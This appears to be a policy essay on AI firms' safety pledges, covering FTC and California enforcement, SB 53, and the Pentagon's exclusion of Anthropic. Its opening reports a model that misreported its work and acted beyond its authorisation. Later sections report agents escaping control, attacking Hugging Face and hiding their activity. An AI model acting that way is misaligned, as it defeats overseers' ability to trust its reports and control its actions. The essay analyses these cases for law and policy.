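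GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tried to use outside tools even when that was risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

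This is evidence against the view that a company will always find a reason to release. OpenAI had a finished product, a release date and an audience of developers arriving the next day. A week earlier, it had also said it would pause training its top models on tasks that use outside tools.

It is weaker evidence that companies keep their promises, because it is unclear whether OpenAI had promised this. The Preparedness Framework mainly covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Jain spoke of a "bar" for honesty and for staying within a task, but news reports do not connect it to any published threshold. If the bar was internal, OpenAI could have lowered it in September without anyone outside the company noticing.

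OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest danger level in its published framework, with stronger safeguards, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of an unpublished standard. Both decisions may have been right, since a dangerous ability can be easier to contain than a tendency to disobey. But someone who had read only the published framework would have had trouble predicting either decision, which is awkward for supporters of published thresholds.

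OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another incident like the attack on Hugging Face would have hurt its business. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra during the delay. A harder test of whether it keeps its safety promises would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

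### What would show that a promise changed behaviour

The simplest useful evidence would be a record of what companies did before they promised anything. In an invented example, 20 per cent of signatories had a programme against insider theft in 2022 and 60 per cent had one in 2024, while the share among similar companies that never signed rose from 10 to 35 per cent. The signatories gained 40 percentage points and the others 25, so the pledge might account for the 15-point difference. Even real figures would be open to the objection that companies sign pledges when they already intend to do the work, but they would be far more informative than a score from a single date.

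Decisions that cost a company money also help show whether it keeps its safety promises, if it published its threshold in advance. The most convincing case would be a model that passed every commercial test but failed a published safety threshold, with dated internal records showing that managers wanted to release it and held back because of the promise. An outside auditor could confirm this without publishing the records.

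Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to find models safe. Staff would have felt little such pressure if they had expected the company to ignore its commitment to pause, so his account suggests that the commitment affected Anthropic while it lasted. However, some of the effect may have been to make the company less willing to recognise a danger.

Companies could supply much of this evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each part and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment could go further by stating, before their first deadline on 31 December, which of the commitment's controls and audits they already had when they signed.

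## Whether existing law can enforce a company's promises

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the White House pledge of July 2023. This is partly right. US consumer law forbids a company to deceive its customers, and breaking a promise can amount to deception, but the law doesn't oblige a company to keep every promise.

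### The FTC's test for deception

Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company made a representation, which can be an express claim, an implied one or a misleading omission.
2. The representation was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose to buy or do.

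The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a company promises on its website that "we will publish a test report before release", then sells a new model without publishing one. The claim is express, and anyone can check whether the report exists. A hospital that bought the model on its release day could reasonably have believed the results were public. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a hospital may well care about safety tests. The company could argue that it meant to publish a report when it made the promise and later changed its mind. That defence would be much weaker if the company left the promise on its website while selling the model.

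The Joint Commitment's phrase "robust internal controls" would be much harder to enforce. If a company had no controls at all, the claim would be false on any reading. But if it had three employees who checked some of its models, the FTC would have to prove that reasonable customers expected more, and the Joint Commitment sets no standard for the agency to cite. The FTC might also struggle to show that the phrase was material, because few people choose a chatbot based on a document signed at the White House. It would have a better case if the company repeated the claim in its advertising.

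### Precedents from privacy promises

The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. It acted against Snapchat in 2014 and Zoom in 2020 over claims that an engineer could test. Snapchat had told users that messages would disappear, even though recipients had simple ways to keep them. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could unlock customers' meetings.

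The FTC has also enforced vaguer promises. Twitter said in its privacy policy that it used administrative, physical and electronic measures to protect users' information. After hackers gained administrative control of the service twice in 2009, the FTC charged Twitter with deception, citing basic failures such as weak controls on passwords. Security experts agreed on those basics, but they have no comparable agreement yet on how to control a frontier model, so a promise of "robust" measures is harder to enforce in AI than in data security.

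Companies usually pay little for a first offence. Facebook paid nothing when it settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2011, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The FTC told senators in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the Supreme Court's later decision in AMG Capital Management prevents it from using its main route to federal court to recover money for deceived consumers. A company that broke an AI safety promise for the first time would therefore probably be ordered to change its conduct and face large penalties only if it disobeyed.

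### The FTC's record on AI

No FTC case over a frontier safety pledge is publicly known. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most of the agency's AI cases under President Biden concerned deceptive claims about what a product could do. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, supported those cases because they held AI companies to the same standards of honesty as companies in every other industry. But he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, which made an AI writing tool, because the case blamed the developer for fraud that its users might commit. His reasoning would still allow a case about a company's own false safety claims.

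The administration has not prioritized enforcing AI companies' safety promises. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC investigations and orders to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In its April 2026 testimony, the FTC listed priorities including fraud, ticket sales, children's safety online and data security, but not AI safety promises.

The escapes of AI agents in the summer increased the FTC's interest. On 30 September, the day after the companies signed the Joint Commitment, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said the agency planned to demand information and seek testimony from top executives. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations,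 according to Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

The investigation covers unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice can be unfair because it causes serious harm that consumers can't avoid, even if the company never promised anything. The FTC could therefore win a case over rogue agents without establishing that safety pledges are enforceable.

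### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing whether a state consumer law covers safety claims about frontier models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. The complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

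"Constant oversight" is a fairly precise claim, and OpenAI has admitted that it was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its lawyers may reply that customers never relied on statements about internal tests.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. California wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers, each would owe $2.5 billion.

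OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major lab has identified. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company also denies stonewalling the investigation. No court has ruled on the allegations. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to hand over evidence. Internal records could also show whether OpenAI's safety promises affected its decisions, though the public may never see them if the parties settle.

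Florida sued OpenAI in June, and at least seven other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT users. Four of Florida's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. These suits fit consumer law more easily because the people who heard that ChatGPT was safe are also the ones allegedly harmed by using it.

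Private plaintiffs have a harder time. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September under the Unfair Competition Law, although OpenAI's agents had not hacked the group. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports the group's argument that the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which lends the claim some support. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

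A plaintiff in Hawaii has sought something closer to direct enforcement of a promise. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he says he is seeking a pause on OpenAI's products there until the company, among other things, reinstates its commitment to spend 20 per cent of its resources on alignment and safety research. Deception law is poorly suited to this, since it can stop a company from misleading people about a promise but seldom makes the company revive one it has openly dropped.

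### What companies tell investors

Securities law applies when a company misleads investors. A listed company can be liable for a materially false statement about safety if it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule is stricter for a prospectus or other document filed to sell shares in a public offering, because investors usually do not have to prove intent.

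The case against Boeing is a useful precedent. After the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, the company assured the public that the plane was safe, although it knew that a flight-control system needed fixing. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged Boeing with misleading investors, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $200 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Courts usually dismiss investors' complaints about general statements such as "safety is our priority", because no sensible investor would rely on them. Investors sue over their own losses, so they would have little to claim if a company broke a safety promise and its share price rose, however much danger the company had created for everyone else.

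### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

Under California's SB 53, the state doesn't have to show that a broken promise misled any customer or investor. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased model weights;
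- publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

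The duty to publish summaries requires companies to publish something close to a test report before release, whether or not they have promised to.

A company that breaks any of these duties can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Employees responsible for managing the most serious risks can bring their own suits if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a breach. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

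Late amendments weakened the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Gallagher points out that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion. At that valuation, a $1 million fine is like a $1 fine for someone with $730,000.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised not to release a model at that level without safeguards. In its safety report, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but was treating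 it as "high" because it could not rule this out.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards were meant to guard against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. They are separate from measures to stop criminals from misusing the model. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, notes that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

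OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

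Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and said the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, not in the report that accompanied it.

The critics have the better argument about caution. OpenAI assumed that the model had a dangerous level of hacking ability because it could not rule this out. Yet it assumed that the model lacked autonomy, which it also could not measure reliably. This difference doesn't prove a breach, because the framework may not have required the same caution about both abilities.

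A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements, not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading would not automatically excuse OpenAI. Courts must interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes, but it has no rule for resolving an unclear framework. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Reading frameworks the same way would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

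The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has taken no publicly known action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### No other public cases

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and no enforcement case under it is publicly known. News reports of California's November suit mention no SB 53 claim, even though the suit concerns a frontier developer whose models escaped its control.

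The definition of a critical safety incident may be one reason. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack by a model counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the Hugging Face attack.

Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test the developer designed to bring out that behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity during a test of hacking ability, not of deceit, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI had to report the attack within 15 days.

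Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI did, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries in January 2027. These should at least show whether developers are using the system, but they may reveal little about any one company if they cover only a few incidents.

### Why companies may promise less

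Suppose one company's framework says that outside experts will test every new model for 20 days, while a rival's says that the company will arrange "appropriate testing". Both companies then allow only ten days of testing. Only the company with the more ambitious promise has clearly broken SB 53, so its lawyers will probably advise it to copy the rival's wording next year.

The separate legal frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published may be early examples. Gallagher argues that Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says SB 53 requires little more than choosing a safety plan, following it and being honest about it.

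An ambitious promise is still partly subject to the law after a company moves it into a voluntary document. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the legal framework. If Anthropic said it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew it was not, California might have a case. But Anthropic could avoid that risk by changing the policy openly.

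A developer can also weaken its legally required framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. The company could perhaps adopt a weaker safeguard, release a model under it and publish the justification three weeks later.

A legal minimum would give companies less reason to write vague promises. If the law required 20 days of outside testing, the company that wrote "appropriate testing" would have to provide 20 days too. Legislators could also let companies set the numbers but require every framework to name a test, the result that triggers a safeguard and the safeguard itself. A regulator would then need the power to reject a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

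SB 53 has no such minimum. A developer must describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and outside evaluators, but it chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself and decides how much outside evaluation to use. An earlier version required testing procedures in "specific detail", according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the legislature removed that requirement along with the outside audits. Illinois does require audits, but METR explains that the auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. An audit of a vague framework would therefore be easy to pass.

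Dean Ball thinks SB 53's open-endedness may be a strength, because standards written into a statute can soon go out of date. But that hardly justifies letting a framework omit what the company will do when a model fails a test.

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025 but asked the state for stricter rules in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wanted developers to have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was already paying for stronger safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A legal minimum would make its large rivals pay for such safeguards too.

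## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about procurement, not safety regulation. No law required the military to buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally go elsewhere. But the government went further. The day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, officials tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every business that deals with the military.

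Anthropic's lawsuits made internal emails, a risk memo and sworn statements public, so outsiders can examine officials' motives more closely than in other disputes over the treatment of AI developers. The case also matters to the debate about voluntary commitments, because Anthropic had chosen to put the two restrictions that officials objected to on its own product.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

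US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what happened next in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. The Pentagon had accepted these terms and given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

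In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans from them.

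The Pentagon had a serious objection, which was that an officer facing incoming missiles would have no time to ask Anthropic for an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call the company in real time to request one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the later appeal. He writes that "operational uncertainty" arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

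On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

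### The orders of 27 February and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

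On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, lets agencies exclude a supplier from their information technology more generally. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

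Congress requires companies to challenge section 4713 exclusions directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California. In the California case, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

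### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

The First Amendment limits the government even when it is choosing suppliers. Under the test that Lin applied, a company has to show that:

1. it engaged in protected speech;
2. the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak;
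3. the speech was a substantial motive for the action.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. For example, if a city drops a caterer that refused to lower its prices and also criticised the mayor, the city must prove that it would have dropped the caterer over the prices alone, not just that it could have.

Courts give the government more leeway to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. In those cases, they weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. This approach is named after Pickering v. Board of Education, a 1968 case. Lin thought it did not fit because telling private companies not to deal with each other goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even if Pickering applied.

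#### The evidence of retaliation

Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's four-page memo of 2 March provided the government's whole rationale for the designation. It listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth had announced the memo's conclusion one business day earlier.

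Officials also acted as if they did not believe Anthropic was dangerous. Hegseth treated Claude as essential to national security when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

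The government's technical case was also weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

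The government's best answer was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because he made the threat two days before Amodei's statement of 26 February and made it conditional on the contract. Lin replied that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She also read a government court filing as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. That reading is harder to accept, since Hegseth had told the company it could escape punishment by signing.

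The breadth of the orders is stronger evidence of punishment. Worry about Claude in weapons systems cannot explain why the president ordered civilian agencies to stop using it, or why Hegseth told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors.

#### Due process and the statute

Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process. The government generally owes a company notice and a chance to respond before it damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. It can act first in an emergency, but Lin found no evidence of one. A hearing might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude.

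On the statute, Lin relied on section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She concluded that Congress was concerned with covert attacks, and that a company openly insisting on its contract terms is not carrying one out.

The Pentagon had skipped required steps too. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it himself. The law also requires Hegseth to discuss milder measures, but he discussed none in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees.

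Lin left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

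Congress defined the risk more broadly in section 4713, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or control its use. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whether or not the company means well. Anthropic's later petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

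Katsas gave two main reasons for thinking the risk was real. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

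Lin had described what appear to be some of the same events very differently. In Lin's account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's role in the military operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

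The two judges were partly talking about different stages of a model's development and use. Lin was right that Anthropic could not enforce its contract by interfering with a model the Pentagon was already running, but Anthropic could train the next model to refuse a task, as Katsas said. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch most refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in unusual battlefield conditions.

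The majority also had to decide whether a milder measure would have been enough. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow review of each system that used Claude. He doubted that the label had done much extra harm, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. He reasoned that an ordinary contract termination citing the same security concerns would have hurt the company's reputation just as much.

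Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, he held that the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly, and that notifying Anthropic promptly and letting it respond afterwards was enough. This part of the ruling is weak because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the supposedly urgent risk, and the Clearinghouse's docket shows that Anthropic received the decision on its request for reconsideration only in early June.

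On the speech claim, he found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. The Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports. In her dissent, she argued that the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts.

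She warned that a contractor with its own lawful restrictions would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review gives an example of how broadly the majority's reading might apply. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access to a product, so officials might be able to label it a supply chain risk.

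Henderson's reading of the list is better. If any deliberate limit on a product counts as manipulation, Congress had little reason to mention sabotage or malice. But Congress chose a more neutral word in section 4713 than in section 3252, and Katsas was entitled to give that choice some weight.

### Why the two courts reached different results

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
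|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | The orders of 27 February and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was notice needed first? | Yes | No |
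| Result | Unlawful; permanent injunction | Upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference between the two rulings. According to National Law Review, Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent by Anthropic. The designation could therefore fail under section 3252 while the exclusion survived under section 4713.

But the statutes do not explain the disagreement over speech, since the same First Amendment applies in both courts. The courts drew different conclusions about why Hegseth acted. The difference between the sweeping orders of 27 February and the narrower exclusion does not account for this, because Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation, and Hegseth made both determinations on the same day.

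Officials may have used the designation mainly as leverage to get the contract they wanted, a motive that neither court adopted. That would explain why Hegseth set a deadline and made two incompatible threats, and why Michael kept negotiating after the designation. Using the designation as leverage is not quite the same as punishing speech, which supports Katsas's view of the First Amendment, but it is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's formal finding that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security. The insults suggest that officials also acted partly out of anger.

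### What other AI companies agreed to

Other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic therefore differed from its rivals on the term that caused the dispute, and the Pentagon did not treat it unfairly by taking its business to them.

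OpenAI's case is less clear. It announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. If that layer can stop OpenAI's model from doing a lawful military task, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to what it called a security risk in Claude. If the layer cannot block anything, the two companies offered different terms. The contract's wording would help settle which is true, but Lin's order does not include it.

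The companies look more alike in their technology. Developers of leading models commonly train them to refuse some requests, and the government conceded that Claude posed no special technical risk. Under Katsas's reading of "manipulate", officials could probably designate several of Anthropic's competitors too. They could then choose which company to exclude, and could base that choice on whether a company was willing to sign the Pentagon's contract.

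No rival is known to have refused the clause, so Anthropic is better compared with any supplier that turns down a contract term. Such a supplier normally loses the contract, but Anthropic also faced a government-wide ban, an attempted boycott by private companies and a label that Congress created with saboteurs in mind. Those penalties are good evidence that officials singled Anthropic out, even though its refusal gave them a legitimate reason to buy from another supplier.

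### Appeals since September

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or as a full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, and that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process. In August, for example, the court required the government to give the Chinese company Hesai notice before labelling it a "Chinese military company", unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

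Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons afterwards. They also warned that no developer could keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. This warning would apply to any company whose safety policy conflicts with the "all lawful uses" clause, but not to safeguards that the Pentagon accepts or does not notice.

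On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No rehearing decision or settlement is publicly known.

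In California, Lin's permanent injunction was still in place in October, and there had been no further action in the case, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

For now, Lin's injunction protects defence contractors that use Claude in unrelated business, but the section 4713 exclusion bars them from using it in their Pentagon work. The two kinds of work can be hard to separate. For instance, a contractor may not know whether it can keep a payroll program built on Claude if the program also pays engineers on a Pentagon contract. Some contractors may decide it is easier to drop Anthropic altogether.

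## How the US government handled new models from different companies

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. It sent Anthropic an export control order and OpenAI a request. These cases are a better test than the Pentagon dispute of whether the government treats rival developers alike, because they concern what companies may sell to the public and the two companies' models had similar hacking abilities.

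### CAISI's testing agreements

The government had arranged early access to new models well before June. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements since August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do separately from how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can be classified.

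The agreements cover testing, research and information sharing. NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a release, so if CAISI finds a dangerous ability in a model, it can tell the company and other officials, but someone else would have to delay the release.

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

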